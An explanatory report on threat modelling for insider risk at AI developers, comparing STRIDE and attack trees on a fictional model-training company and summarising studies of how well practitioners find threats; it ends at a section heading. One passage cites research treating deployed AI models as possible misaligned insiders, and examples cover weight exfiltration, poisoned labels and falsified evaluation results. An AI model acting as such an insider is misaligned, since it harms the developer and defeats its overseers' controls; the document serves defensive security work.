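# Threat modelling for insider risk in AI systems: STRIDE, attack trees and their extensions

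## Threat modelling, insiders and the stages of an AI system

Threat modelling means working out, from a description of a system, what an attacker could do to it and which defences matter most. Engineers often do it at a whiteboard, ideally before building anything, because a flaw is much easier to fix in a drawing than in a running product. The resulting threat model describes the system, what could go wrong in it, who could cause it and what the organisation does about it. Two of the best-known methods are STRIDE, a checklist of six types of threat, and attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into steps. AI companies can use both, but both tend to miss insiders, who already have access to the data and models and know where the defences are weak.

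### The four questions

In most current threat modelling, a team asks what it is working on, what can go wrong with it, how it will respond, and whether it has done the job well. Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, defends the wording of these four questions almost word by word in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), and dates it to a long revision between 2006 and 2014. He objects, for example, to "What are we building?" because a team that asks this feels bound to analyse the whole product, including finished parts that nobody wants to reopen.

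Teams usually answer "What are we working on?" with a data flow diagram, which shows outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. They add trust boundaries where data or commands pass between parties that the organisation trusts to different degrees. Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* gives the border between the public internet and a private network as an example, and advises that calls across a boundary often need a check of the caller's identity and permissions.

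STRIDE and attack trees are used mostly to answer the question "What can go wrong?", which is framed in terms of assets and threats. An asset is anything worth protecting. Tufts University's examples include credit card data, machine learning models and their training data, and intangible things such as customers' trust. A threat is something that can go wrong with an asset. A good description of a threat includes the actor, the conditions that must already hold, the action and the consequences. "A hacker steals the model" is a poor description because it leaves out what the hacker needs beforehand and what the loss would mean. A better one is "An engineer who is about to leave, and whose account can still read the model's files, copies them to a private drive, after which a competitor can run the model."

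A vulnerability is a weakness that makes a threat possible. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards institute, applies the term to security procedures and internal controls as well as software. This broader definition matters for insider risk because a company can have a vulnerability even when its software works as designed, for example if one employee can publish a new model without a colleague having to review it.

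A mitigation is a measure that makes a threat harder to carry out or limits the damage. It is one of four answers to "What are we going to do about it?"; the others are to eliminate the threat, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Shostack describes a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents which the company never uses again. The company could mitigate the threat by protecting the pictures, but it would be cheaper to eliminate it by no longer collecting them.

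To answer "Did we do a good job?", the team compares its diagram with what the engineers built and checks that each threat has a test. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, ask instead whether they did a good *enough* job. Shostack grants that this wording helps beginners but thinks it draws attention away from the long run. The answer is less certain for AI. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine points out that a generative model's outputs vary from one trial to the next, so passing a test gives only statistical assurance.

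Every threat model also rests on assumptions. Tufts University lists several that a team should challenge, including the assumption that all authenticated users mean well.

### Who counts as an insider

People usually think of an insider as someone inside an organisation's security perimeter, as opposed to outside it. One of NIST's definitions of *insider* follows this picture, describing an entity inside the perimeter that has permission to use a system but uses it in a way that whoever granted the permission did not approve. Under this definition, someone becomes an insider only by misusing the system.

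NPSA, Britain's authority on personnel security, used a similar definition until May 2023, when it widened "insider" to include anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of the organisation's resources. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines the term in nearly the same words. NPSA now uses "insider threat" for insiders who intend to cause harm or are likely to, and "insider event" for activity that does or could cause it. The wider definition of "insider" suits threat modelling better, because a team planning ahead has to consider people who have done nothing wrong, most of whom never will.

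The boundary between inside and outside is another difficulty. Chinchani, Iyer and colleagues call it fuzzy in *Towards A Theory Of Insider Threat Assessment*. An employee who connects from home is physically outside but logically inside, while a visitor to the office may be the reverse. An outside attacker who takes over an internal computer and uses it to learn about nearby machines has become an insider of a sort.

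Bishop, Engle and colleagues (2010), in *A Risk Management Approach to the “Insider Threat”*, go further and abandon the two-way split between insiders and outsiders. They compared five published definitions of “insider” and found conflicts among them. One requires full control of some machines or possession of their keys, while another requires only knowledge of the systems. Bishop and colleagues instead place attackers on a continuum according to the degree and type of their access. It is still possible to draw a line on this continuum to define “insider”, but the line will shift with circumstances, and defences should address the access itself.

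To make this exact they compare the same rule at four levels:

- **Ideal:** Mary may read patients' records in order to compile health statistics.
- **Feasible:** the account "mary" may read patients' records. The purpose has dropped out, because a computer cannot check it, and so has Mary herself, because anyone who gets into the account can act as her.
- **Configured:** the account may read files of a certain type in a certain directory.
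- **Actual:** whatever the account can really do, software flaws included.

P_H denotes the higher level and P_L the lower one. An insider is anyone whose rights differ between P_H and P_L, and an insider attack uses a right that exists in P_L but not in P_H. If Mary sells the records, she commits an insider attack without defeating any technical control. A former employee whose account the administrator forgot to close is also an insider.

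The definition is precise but broad. Read literally, it includes a total stranger who exploits a software flaw, because the flaw gives the stranger rights that the configured rule withholds. Bishop and colleagues say that most people who fit the definition pose little or no threat. It is more useful for finding gaps than for identifying insiders.

A simpler definition is enough for identifying insiders. An insider is a person or program whose authorised access, or knowledge gained through it, could be used to harm the organisation. The definition includes programs because some researchers, such as Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that government agencies and others in high-stakes settings should treat the AI models they deploy as possible sources of insider risk.

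The continuum is most useful for working out which insiders matter for a given asset. Bishop and colleagues pair each resource with a type of access, such as (chief executive's email, read), and then identify who holds every pair that a particular theft requires. In their example, four system administrators can save files to the office desktops and physically reach the machines, but only the two senior ones, Alice and Bob, can also read the chief executive's email. A thief must both read the email and carry it out, so the suspects narrow to Alice, Bob and anyone who can get into either of their accounts.

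### Motives and advantages

People with the same access can cause harm for different reasons. A malicious insider acts for gain or out of a grievance. A careless one means no harm but ignores a rule or makes a mistake. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) quotes Fortinet's security chief, who thinks most insider data loss comes from carelessness, such as sending a file to the wrong address or uploading one to an unapproved AI tool.

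A coerced insider acts under someone else's pressure. CISA's list of insider types doesn't include coercion. The closest type is collusion, where an insider works with an outside party, often criminals who recruited them. The explicit mention of coercion comes from the head of a security vendor, again in SecureWorld, which is weak evidence of how often it happens. The category is still useful because a coerced employee may have no grudge for a manager to notice.

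An insider is impersonated when an outsider uses an employee's account and the employee takes no part in the attack. Bishop and colleagues imagine Alice's son downloading a malicious program on the family computer. When she later logs in to work, the program records her keystrokes and its author gets her password.

An audit log, the record of who did what in a system, will often show the same entry in all these cases: this account opened this file at this time. Motives are no easier to guess beforehand. When researchers asked human resources experts to rate the risk posed by combinations of twelve warning signs, such as disgruntlement, the raters agreed only in part (an R² of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Bishop and colleagues therefore separate who could attack from who is likely to, and start with who could, as threat modelling mostly does.

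An insider has three advantages over an outside attacker: access, knowledge of the system's flaws, and colleagues' trust. The insider already has access that an outsider would first have to gain. Chinchani and colleagues note that someone familiar with the targets and the countermeasures can attack after little or no reconnaissance. Such a person also has strong reasons to stay hidden, since the employer knows exactly whom to prosecute. Trust can weaken review, because a reviewer who approves a friend's change without reading it has in effect let the friend approve it alone.

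Bishop and colleagues would treat all of this as access because, in their view, knowledge and trust matter only through what they let a person do. Separating access, knowledge and trust still helps in choosing defences, since tighter permissions do nothing about a reviewer who has stopped reading.

### From raw data to a running model

An AI pipeline is the sequence of stages from collecting data through training and evaluation to running the model for users. The developer first collects text, images or records from the web, suppliers or its own customers. Labellers then mark items with the answer the model should learn to give, such as "harmful" or "harmless" for a message. Large language models learn first from enormous amounts of unlabelled text, then from labelled examples that shape their answers.

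In training, a program runs the examples through the model and, after each batch, adjusts the model's internal numbers, called model weights, to bring its outputs closer to the wanted ones. The weights are the main product of all the work up to this point, and anyone with a copy can run the model. They are also nearly unreadable. A reviewer can compare two versions of an ordinary program line by line, but further training may change almost every weight, and the reviewer can learn very little from a list of the changes about what the model will now do.

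Developers therefore rely on evaluation, in which they run the model on questions kept back from training and score the answers. At release they choose which version of the weights to run, who can use it, and which filters to apply. People then use the model, and developers may save some of their conversations as data for the next version, which starts the pipeline again.

CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide in September 2026, and press accounts differ on how much it covers these stages. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the guide warns that insiders with privileged access could poison training data, altering it so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants, or could alter the model's parameters, which include its weights. SecureWorld and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* describe the AI material more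 narrowly, as covering the use of AI to manipulate or deceive. Even the fuller account mentions only data and parameters. An employee could do comparable harm without touching either, by falsifying an evaluation result or pointing the release at the wrong version of the weights.

### The example developer

Methods are easier to compare on a single system, so the example developer is a fictional company that trains a language model and sells access to it over the internet. Its staff, rules and any numbers are invented. It has five staff roles. The data engineer collects text and manages the labels. The training engineer runs the training and saves the weights. The evaluator tests each new version and reports the result to the release engineer, who puts the version into service. The security administrator opens and closes accounts and keeps the records of what everyone does.

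The company keeps its important assets in four stores: the labelled data, the weights, the release configuration (the settings that determine which version runs, for which customers and with which filters) and the audit log. The other three stores add an entry to the log whenever someone opens or changes something in them.

| Role | Labelled data | Weights | Release configuration | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
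| Data engineer | read, change | none | none | none |
| Training engineer | read | read, change | none | none |
| Evaluator | none | read | read | none |
| Release engineer | none | read | read, change | none |
| Security administrator | can grant access | can grant access | can grant access | read, change |

Matching access to assets, as Bishop and colleagues do, distinguishes the five people, whereas the binary view classes them all simply as insiders. Suppose the worry is that someone copies the weights, and that everyone has a company laptop that can store the files and be taken out of the building. The theft then requires (weights, read), (laptop, write) and (laptop, take home). The training engineer, the evaluator and the release engineer hold all three pairs, while the data engineer lacks the first. The security administrator also lacks it, but can grant it to any account, including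 the administrator's own, and then edit the log entry that recorded the grant. A thief with the evaluator's password has the same access as the evaluator. If the worry is altered labels instead, the data engineer becomes the main concern and the evaluator is no longer a concern.

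## How STRIDE finds threats from a diagram of the system

STRIDE began in an internal Microsoft journal article, *The threats to our products*, in which Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) asked every product team to check its designs against six types of threat, whose initials make up the name. According to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*, the public could not read the article for more than a decade. By then Microsoft had described the method in several books and in *Threat Modeling*, an article by four of its staff (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues).

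Kohnfelder and Garg explained each type of threat and listed the kinds of product it could affect, but they did not yet tell teams to draw the system. Many teams looked for threats by brainstorming. Shostack writes in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that this may work for experts but gives no assurance that a second session would find the same threats. Two colleagues, Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard, then went through records of known security flaws and noticed that certain threats kept turning up in certain parts of a system. This led to a more methodical version of STRIDE, in which a team draws the system and works through the drawing piece by piece.

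### The six types of threat

Each type of threat violates a property that a secure system should have. The pairs below come from Shostack's *STRIDE chart* (2007), and the illustrations come from the example developer.

| Type of threat | Property it violates | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | A stranger uses the model through a customer's account |
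| Tampering: modifying data or code | Integrity | Someone alters labels in a delivery from a supplier |
| Repudiation: denying an action | Non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did what | A supplier denies having sent a mislabelled batch |
| Information disclosure: exposing information to someone with no right to see it | Confidentiality | A competitor obtains the weights |
| Denial of service: stopping or slowing a service | Availability | A flood of requests keeps the model from answering |
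| Elevation of privilege: gaining abilities without permission | Authorisation | A customer's request makes the company's server run commands |

The types overlap. Someone who steals a password to read a private file starts with spoofing and ends with information disclosure. Kohnfelder and Garg also point out that tampering with a security log can lead to repudiation. A design team needn't worry much about which label it chooses, as long as it writes the threat down.

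### Drawing the system

Microsoft's data flow diagrams use four shapes. As Shostack explains, a rectangle stands for an outside party (anything beyond the team's control) and a circle for a process (running code). Parallel lines stand for a data store, such as a file or database, and an arrow for a data flow. Microsoft chose these diagrams because engineers find them easy to understand and because many attacks on software travel with the data.

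The team then draws trust boundaries as dotted lines between parts of the system that have different privileges. Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling* prescribes three checks for every data flow that crosses a boundary: who is sending the data, whether the sender has permission, and whether the data are what they should be.

The example developer's diagram has two outside parties, the customer and a data contractor who supplies labelled text. The four processes are intake, which checks and files the contractor's deliveries; training; evaluation; and inference, which runs the model to answer customers. The diagram also shows the company's four data stores. The team draws one boundary around the company, another between development and the live service, and a third around the audit log.

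| From | To | What flows | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data contractor | Intake | Text and labels | Company |
| Intake | Labelled data | Accepted batches | None |
| Labelled data | Training | Training examples | None |
| Training | Weights | A new version of the weights | None |
| Weights | Evaluation | The version to test | None |
| Evaluation | Release configuration | Test result and version number | Development to service |
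| Release configuration | Inference | Version to run, customers, filters | None |
| Weights | Inference | The released version | Development to service |
| Customer | Inference | Questions | Company |
| Inference | Customer | Answers | Company |
| The other three stores | Audit log | Who opened or changed what | Audit log |

The last row combines three arrows, one from each store. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen describe this shortcut, known as reduction, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. If several elements of the same type face the same threats, the team can analyse them as one.

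### Seventy-four questions

In STRIDE-per-element, the team takes each element in turn and considers only the types of threat that tend to affect that kind of element. For an outside party, these are spoofing and repudiation. For a process, they are all six types. For data stores and data flows, they are tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. The team also considers repudiation for a store that serves as a log, because an attacker may delete the evidence.

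| Elements | Number | Types of threat | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside parties (data contractor, customer) | 2 | S, R | 4 |
| Processes (intake, training, evaluation, inference) | 4 | S, T, R, I, D, E | 24 |
| Ordinary stores (labelled data, weights, release configuration) | 3 | T, I, D | 9 |
| Audit log | 1 | T, R, I, D | 4 |
| Data flows | 11 | T, I, D | 33 |
| Total | 21 | | 74 |

The table saves a good deal of work, since asking about all six types for every element in the diagram would take 126 questions. Shostack says the table, which Microsoft created, concentrates on the kinds of flaw for which the company issues updates, and he doesn't claim that it suits everyone. He notes that it omits "information disclosure by external entity", which would describe some privacy problems. Because of this omission, the table would not prompt the example developer to consider a data contractor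 who sells the same labelled text to a competitor.

When the answer to a question is yes, the team chooses a mitigation, and the property that the threat violates narrows the choice. Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), for example, recommends countering information disclosure with measures that protect confidentiality, such as access control or encryption. Shostack ranks redesigning the system first, followed by a standard defence, a custom one "with caution", and finally accepting the risk. In the last step, validation, the team compares the diagram with the finished code and checks that it has covered every element and that each threat has a mitigation.

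Five of the 74 questions show how this goes, with invented details.

Someone could pose as the data contractor, because the contractor's staff share one upload password and a former worker still knows it. The developer therefore gives each worker a separate key and cancels it when that person leaves. A tester then tries to upload a batch with a cancelled key and confirms that intake refuses it.

Intake opens files that outsiders wrote, so elevation of privilege is a serious possibility. A malformed file could exploit a flaw in the program that reads it and run commands with intake's permissions, including permission to write to the labelled data. The team prefers to redesign intake so that a separate program, with no access to any store, opens each file and passes on only plain text. The tester gives this program a malicious file and checks that nothing else in the system has changed.

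Tampering is a threat to the flow from evaluation to the release configuration, because someone could change a "fail" to a "pass" on the way. The evaluation program can digitally sign each result, and the release configuration can reject any version without a valid signature. The tester checks this defence by changing one digit in a signed result and trying to release the version. The signature proves only that the result came from the evaluation program, so a result from the wrong test would still have a valid signature.

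The team asks about information disclosure on the flow from the weights to inference. Anyone who can read that traffic can copy the weights, so the company encrypts it, and the tester records some of it to confirm that it is unreadable. But the inference process has to decrypt the weights to run them, so encrypting the traffic doesn't protect them there, and the team must ask about disclosure again when it reaches that process.

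Finally, someone could deny an action that the audit log should prove. The log would not be reliable evidence in a dispute, because the security administrator can edit it. The company therefore sends a copy of every entry to storage that another person controls and that accepts additions but no changes. The tester edits an entry in the log and checks that the copy still shows the original.

None of the 21 elements is an employee. The evaluator reports the result and the release engineer acts on it, but the diagram shows only an arrow between evaluation and the release configuration. The team could draw both people as outside parties, since Shostack's examples of outside parties include people, but it would then ask only whether someone could impersonate them and whether they could deny what they did.

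### Elements or interactions

The other main variant, STRIDE-per-interaction, applies the six types to each exchange between two components instead of to each component separately, as Wong, Chekole and colleagues (2021) explain in *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers*. In the per-element version, the team asks once whether something could pose as the inference process. In the per-interaction version, it asks this for each exchange. When a customer sends a question, the impostor could be a fake website that collects customers' questions. When inference fetches the weights, the impostor could be a fake server that requests the weights and gets them. A careful team could find both threats with either version, but the per-interaction version makes the fake server harder to overlook.

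STRIDE per interaction needs a longer reference table than STRIDE per element. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, quote Shostack's textbook as calling the per-interaction variant "too complex to use without a reference chart handy". Microsoft's materials don't make clear which variant to use. Microsoft presented per-interaction as a big improvement in the 2014 version of its free Threat Modeling Tool, but the tool's documentation lists "STRIDE per Element" among its features.

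### How many threats people find

Scandariato and colleagues studied STRIDE's cost and effectiveness with 57 master's students in computer science, in what they describe as the first empirical study of the subject. They call it a descriptive study rather than a controlled experiment because it measured how people perform with STRIDE without comparing it to anything else. Over the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing a digital newspaper, working from about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue of known threats. The teams had to consider insiders as well as outsiders. Two of the researchers marked the reports independently and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats.

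On average, the teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. An average of 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, but the teams found only 36% of the threats that applied to the system. In the third year, 16 more students analysed a version that already had login and permission controls. They did slightly worse, finding 0.5 correct threats per hour. Of the threats they reported, 76% were correct, and they found 31% of the applicable ones.

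One team raised the average by finding 53 of 55 applicable threats. Without it, the share found in the first two years drops to about 29%. The number of correct threats a team found did not correlate with the hours it spent. Most students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and they seemed not to realise how much they had missed. That may be the most worrying finding for a company that relies on its own engineers to say when the analysis is finished.

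The low share of threats found needs some care, however, because the researchers used the catalogue to decide what a team had missed and counted a reported threat as correct only if it matched an entry. If a student reported a real threat that the catalogue's compilers had overlooked, it could only lower the team's score. The study therefore shows how well people apply a known list to a new system, but much less about how well they spot threats that aren't on it.

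A complete analysis would also take a long time. The researchers estimated that, without reduction, a single analyst would need up to seven working days for the smallest diagram in the first two years, which had seven elements, and up to 26 days for the largest, which had 26 elements. The example developer's diagram has 21 elements, towards the upper end of that range, and each of its 74 questions may cover several threats.

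The exercise seemed to improve the students' designs. Beforehand, the third-year teams had assumed the system would somehow confirm who its users were. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. Some also wanted to encrypt stored data in case an insider got around the permissions. Scandariato and colleagues treat this as a preliminary observation because there were only four teams and no comparison group.

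Later experiments compared the per-element and per-interaction variants. Katja Tuma and Riccardo Scandariato ran one with 110 students in 2018. The per-element teams found 4.35 correct threats per hour, against 3.27 for the per-interaction teams, and 62% of the threats they reported were correct, against 58%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the variants did differ significantly in the share of real threats that teams found. Mbaka and Tuma repeated the experiment with 45 students, nearly all working in pairs, who had about two hours to analyse a home monitoring system. This time the per-element groups found 2.5 correct threats per hour, against 3.57 for the per-interaction groups, and 40% of the threats they reported were correct, against 43%. Again neither difference was significant, and the researchers couldn't show that the variants were equivalent either. They did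 not measure the share of real threats found.

The drop from 81% correct to about 40% should be read as a result of differences between the studies, not a change in STRIDE itself. Mbaka and Tuma marked strictly, counting a threat as wrong if the students put it under the wrong type or left out the description, and one group alone handed in 63 wrong answers. Their students also had far less time than the earlier teams, which had spent an average of 25 hours of combined work. The hourly rates aren't comparable either, because Scandariato and colleagues added up the hours of every team member, while Mbaka and Tuma measured each group's elapsed time.

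In all three studies, students identified fewer threats of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of tampering, information disclosure or denial of service. Repudiation also had the most errors in the newspaper study, where about half the repudiation threats students reported were wrong. Many were too vague for the markers to tell how the attack would work.

None of these studies tested professionals, who might do better. But the students in the newspaper study had more training than many professionals. Shostack estimated in the same period that most practitioners at Microsoft had received at most two hours of training in the previous few years.

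Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends STRIDE to novices, who might otherwise forget a whole category of threat, but warns that it can miss design flaws that only "thinking like an attacker" will catch. This advice is sound but hard to follow. Shostack found that the phrase meant nothing to many engineers, some of whom were reluctant to admit it. He suggests that security experts try thinking like a professional chef to understand the difficulty.

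### How organisations use it

Organisations tend to use STRIDE much more loosely than the students did. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 security staff at seven large organisations, in sectors including energy, finance and transport. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre sponsored the work. *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023), written for the Centre, reports the same interviews, so the two publications are one piece of evidence.

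The interviewees mentioned STRIDE more often than any other method of finding threats, and one said their organisation had picked it mainly because it was easy to explain. But teams don't necessarily go through the table element by element. They are more likely to use the six words to start a discussion, which usually ends when nobody can think of anything else. The student experiments are therefore weak evidence of how accurate STRIDE is in these organisations. It might be less accurate without the table, or more accurate because the people in the room know the system.

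Teams often have to correct the diagram before they can discuss threats. One interviewee said that the documentation they received was almost never up to date. Because STRIDE starts from the diagram, the team asks no questions about a process missing from it. Another interviewee complained that the time needed grows "exponentially" with the number of data flows. The per-element table adds only three questions per flow, so the number of questions grows linearly, but each question can start a long discussion, and teams lose interest when sessions run long.

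Follow-up is weak too. Whether anyone fixes the problems usually depends on the development team and on the product owner, who sets its priorities. Most threat models are done only once, although the interviewees agreed that teams should revisit them. Security staff are also working through a backlog of systems already in use, where a design flaw may be difficult or impossible to remove. Catching a problem earlier can help, and some interviewees said that threat modelling during a purchase had later prevented a ransomware attack. More commonly, interviewees valued the sessions for making developers think about security at all.

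Even these mixed findings may make threat modelling look better than it is, because the sponsor supplied the contacts, most of the interviewees were advocates of threat modelling, and the sample included no organisation that had abandoned it. One interviewee called the belief that threat modelling works "an article of faith".

The interviewees also had trouble deciding which threats to deal with first. STRIDE lists threats but does not rank them. Microsoft once added a risk-scoring scheme called DREAD, but Shostack objected that it gave threats numbers without defining the scales, which made a judgement look like a calculation. One of the Dutch interviewees doubted that a better scheme would help much, because the teams "would still be guessing".

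## How attack trees work out the ways to a goal and their cost

An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal, such as getting a copy of the example developer's weights, and breaks it into steps until each is simple enough to judge on its own. Once a team has assigned each step a cost or probability, it can work out which route is cheapest or most likely to succeed, a ranking that STRIDE does not produce.

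### From fault trees to attack trees

Attack trees take their method from fault trees in safety engineering. An engineer puts an undesired event, such as an airbag inflating for no reason, at the top of a fault tree and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In an example from *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018), the undesired event follows from fault A alone, from A with D, from B with C, or from E with F. Engineers call each of these a cut set. Because A alone is enough, D is unnecessary in the pair A and D. That leaves three minimal cut sets, which are cut sets with no unnecessary faults: A; B and C; and E and F.

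*DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, a survey by Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), traces the use of such trees in security to Weiss in 1991 and the name "attack trees" to Salter and colleagues in 1998. The credit usually goes to the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, whose magazine article *Attack Trees* (1999) made them popular.

The root of an attack tree is the attacker's goal. The nodes below it are subgoals, and the leaves at the bottom are steps that the team does not break down further. An OR node succeeds if any of the nodes directly beneath it succeeds, while an AND node needs all of them. In Schneier's example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open or arranging for it to be installed improperly, so the root is an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop on the owner, which is an AND node because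 the thief must listen in and also get the owner to say the combination aloud.

To build a tree, Schneier advises choosing a goal, listing every attack on it you can think of, and then doing the same for each attack. Someone else then adds what the first person missed, and this review may be repeated over several months. Shostack (2014), in a book chapter also called *Attack Trees*, suggests first branches for people who don't know where to begin, such as getting physical access, subverting the software and subverting a person. He also recommends marking steps that a defence already blocks instead of deleting them, so that later readers can see that someone considered them.

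### An outsider who wants the weights

Suppose an outsider with no account at the example developer wants to copy the weights. The team finds two routes. In route A, the outsider finds out where the company stores the weights, obtains a staff member's credentials, and moves the files out past the monitoring for suspicious transfers. In route B, the outsider compromises a supplier's software that runs on the training machines and can read the weights, but must still move the files out. The costs below are invented and in arbitrary units.

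- **Copy the weights (OR): 100**
  - **Route A, through a staff account (AND): 100**
    - Find the store that holds the weights: 20
    - Obtain staff credentials: 30
    - Move the data past monitoring: 50
  - **Route B, through a supplier (AND): 140**
    - Compromise the supplier's software: 90
    - Move the data past monitoring: 50

The team calculates upward from the leaves. An attacker has to pay for every step under an AND node, so the team adds those costs. At an OR node the attacker can choose, so the team takes the lowest cost:

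min(20 + 30 + 50, 90 + 50) = min(100, 140) = 100

The company then considers requiring a physical security key at every login, which the team thinks would cost the outsider another 50 to get around. Obtaining credentials would then cost 80 and route A would cost 150 in total, so route B, still at 140, would become the cheapest attack. The keys would raise the cost of the cheapest attack by only 40, because the outsider can switch routes. Making logins even harder would achieve nothing against this outsider until the company also dealt with the supplier.

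Better monitoring would do more, because both routes include moving the data out. If monitoring added 50 to the cost of that step, the routes would cost 150 and 190, so the cheapest attack would cost 50 more.

Schneier shows the same effect with the safe. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. Paying that person more might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cheapest attack would then cost $60,000, presumably for hiring thugs to make threats.

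The costs matter only relative to what the attacker stands to gain. If a copy of the weights were worth 120 to the outsider, route A would be worth the expense before the company introduced security keys, but neither route would be afterwards.

### Other questions for the same tree

The team can use the same tree to find the least skill an attacker needs, or the fastest attack, by changing the values on the leaves and the rules for combining them. The rules below come from Schneier and from Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*.

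| Question | At an OR node | At an AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Is the attack possible? | Yes if any child is possible | Yes only if every child is possible |
| Does it require special equipment, skill or access? | Yes only if every child requires it | Yes if any child requires it |
| What does the cheapest attack cost? | Lowest value | Sum |
| What is the lowest skill level that suffices? | Lowest value | Highest value |
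| How likely is the most promising attack to succeed? | Highest value | Product, if the steps are independent |

Yes/no labels are the easiest to apply. If compromising the supplier's software is the only step that takes specialist skill, route B is labelled "yes" and route A "no". The root is also labelled "no", because an attacker without the skill can still use route A. That attacker cannot switch to route B, so the security keys would raise the cost of their cheapest attack by the full 50.

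The answer therefore depends on the attacker, and Schneier insists that a tree is useful only with knowledge of the attackers' skill, access, money and attitude to risk. Organised criminals may pay for an expensive attack and risk prison, while bored graduate students usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail. An employee with credentials would face different costs on the same tree.

### Probabilities and independence

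Probabilities are harder to combine than costs. If two steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the other, the chance of achieving both is the product of their separate chances. Let the outsider have an invented 0.8 chance of finding the store, 0.5 of obtaining credentials, 0.2 of compromising the supplier and 0.5 of getting the data past monitoring. Then:

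- Route A: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2
- Route B: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

An outsider who can try only one route should choose route A, so the value at the root is 0.2. If the outsider tries both, the team needs the chance that at least one succeeds:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Both routes depend on getting past the same monitoring, so they are not independent. If the monitoring would catch either both transfers or neither, the last term, which is the chance that both routes succeed, is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04, and the answer is 0.26. If the routes were independent, that term would be 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and the answer 0.28.

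The steps within route A may not be independent either. An outsider who steals the training engineer's credentials will probably find the weights easily, because that account can open them. If stealing the credentials always led to the weights, the first two steps would have a combined chance of 0.5 instead of 0.4, and route A would succeed a quarter of the time. Kordy and colleagues note in their survey that such calculations need either extra assumptions, such as that all the leaves are independent, or a more complicated method.

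### What a tree means

Two people can draw the same attacks in different ways. In 2005, Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, set out to define when two trees mean the same thing. They define an attack as a collection of leaf steps, and the meaning of a tree as the set of attacks it allows. The subgoals in between help people read the tree but are not part of its meaning. The outsider's tree means just this:

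{find store, obtain credentials, move data}, {compromise supplier, move data}

Since both attacks end by moving the data, the team could redraw the tree with an AND node at the root. One branch would be "move the data", and the other would be a choice between the two routes' remaining steps. The set of attacks stays the same, and the lowest cost is still 50 + min(20 + 30, 90) = 100.

The two costs agree because addition distributes over taking a minimum: x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z). Mauw and Oostdijk show that if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule in this way, and neither rule depends on the order or grouping of the values, then trees with the same meaning always give the same answer.

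Some reasonable questions fail this test. One of their examples is the cost of defending against every attack. The defender needs to block only one step in each attack, so the AND rule takes the lowest cost. The defender must stop all the attacks, so the OR rule adds the costs. Suppose it would cost the example developer 60 to hide the store, 30 to protect credentials, 40 to check the supplier's software and 50 to block the transfer. The original tree gives 30 + 40 = 70, so a team that used only this tree would overspend. The redrawn tree gives min(50, 30 + 40) = 50, which is correct because blocking the transfer stops both routes.

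Mauw and Oostdijk also count repeated steps separately. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) explains why this is only sometimes right, using the example of an attacker who must open three doors with the same key. The number of doors doesn't affect whether the attack is possible, but it does affect how long it takes.

### When one step serves two purposes

The upward calculation can also go wrong when one action satisfies two parts of an AND node. Suppose a thief must both reach the weights and silence an alarm. The thief can get access by stealing a password (cost 3) or bribing an administrator (cost 2), and can silence the alarm by bribing the same administrator or disabling a sensor (cost 4). Working upward counts the bribe twice and gives 2 + 2 = 4, but the thief only has to pay it once, so the true cost is 2. The numbers come from an abstract example by Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg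 and colleagues.

The mistake happens because the calculation carries only a number up from each branch, without recording which steps produced it. The problem doesn't affect cost calculations in the developer's original tree, because an outsider who takes one route moves the data only once.

This weakens one advantage Schneier claims for attack trees. He suggests building a library of trees for common products, so that anyone using a product in a larger system needs only the value at the root of its tree. That is safe if the product's tree shares no steps with the rest of the system, but users can't tell from the root value whether the same administrator looks after both the product and the alarm.

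To get the right answer, the team has to track the steps in each attack and count a shared step only once, which can take far more work. A program can solve a tree without shared steps by visiting each node once. When steps are shared, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that even finding a successful attack with the fewest steps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They offer one that is often fast in practice because it stores the possible combinations compactly. Finding the lowest skill level needed for an attack doesn't have this problem, because the rule takes the highest value instead of adding, so counting a step twice doesn't change the result.

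### Adding the defender

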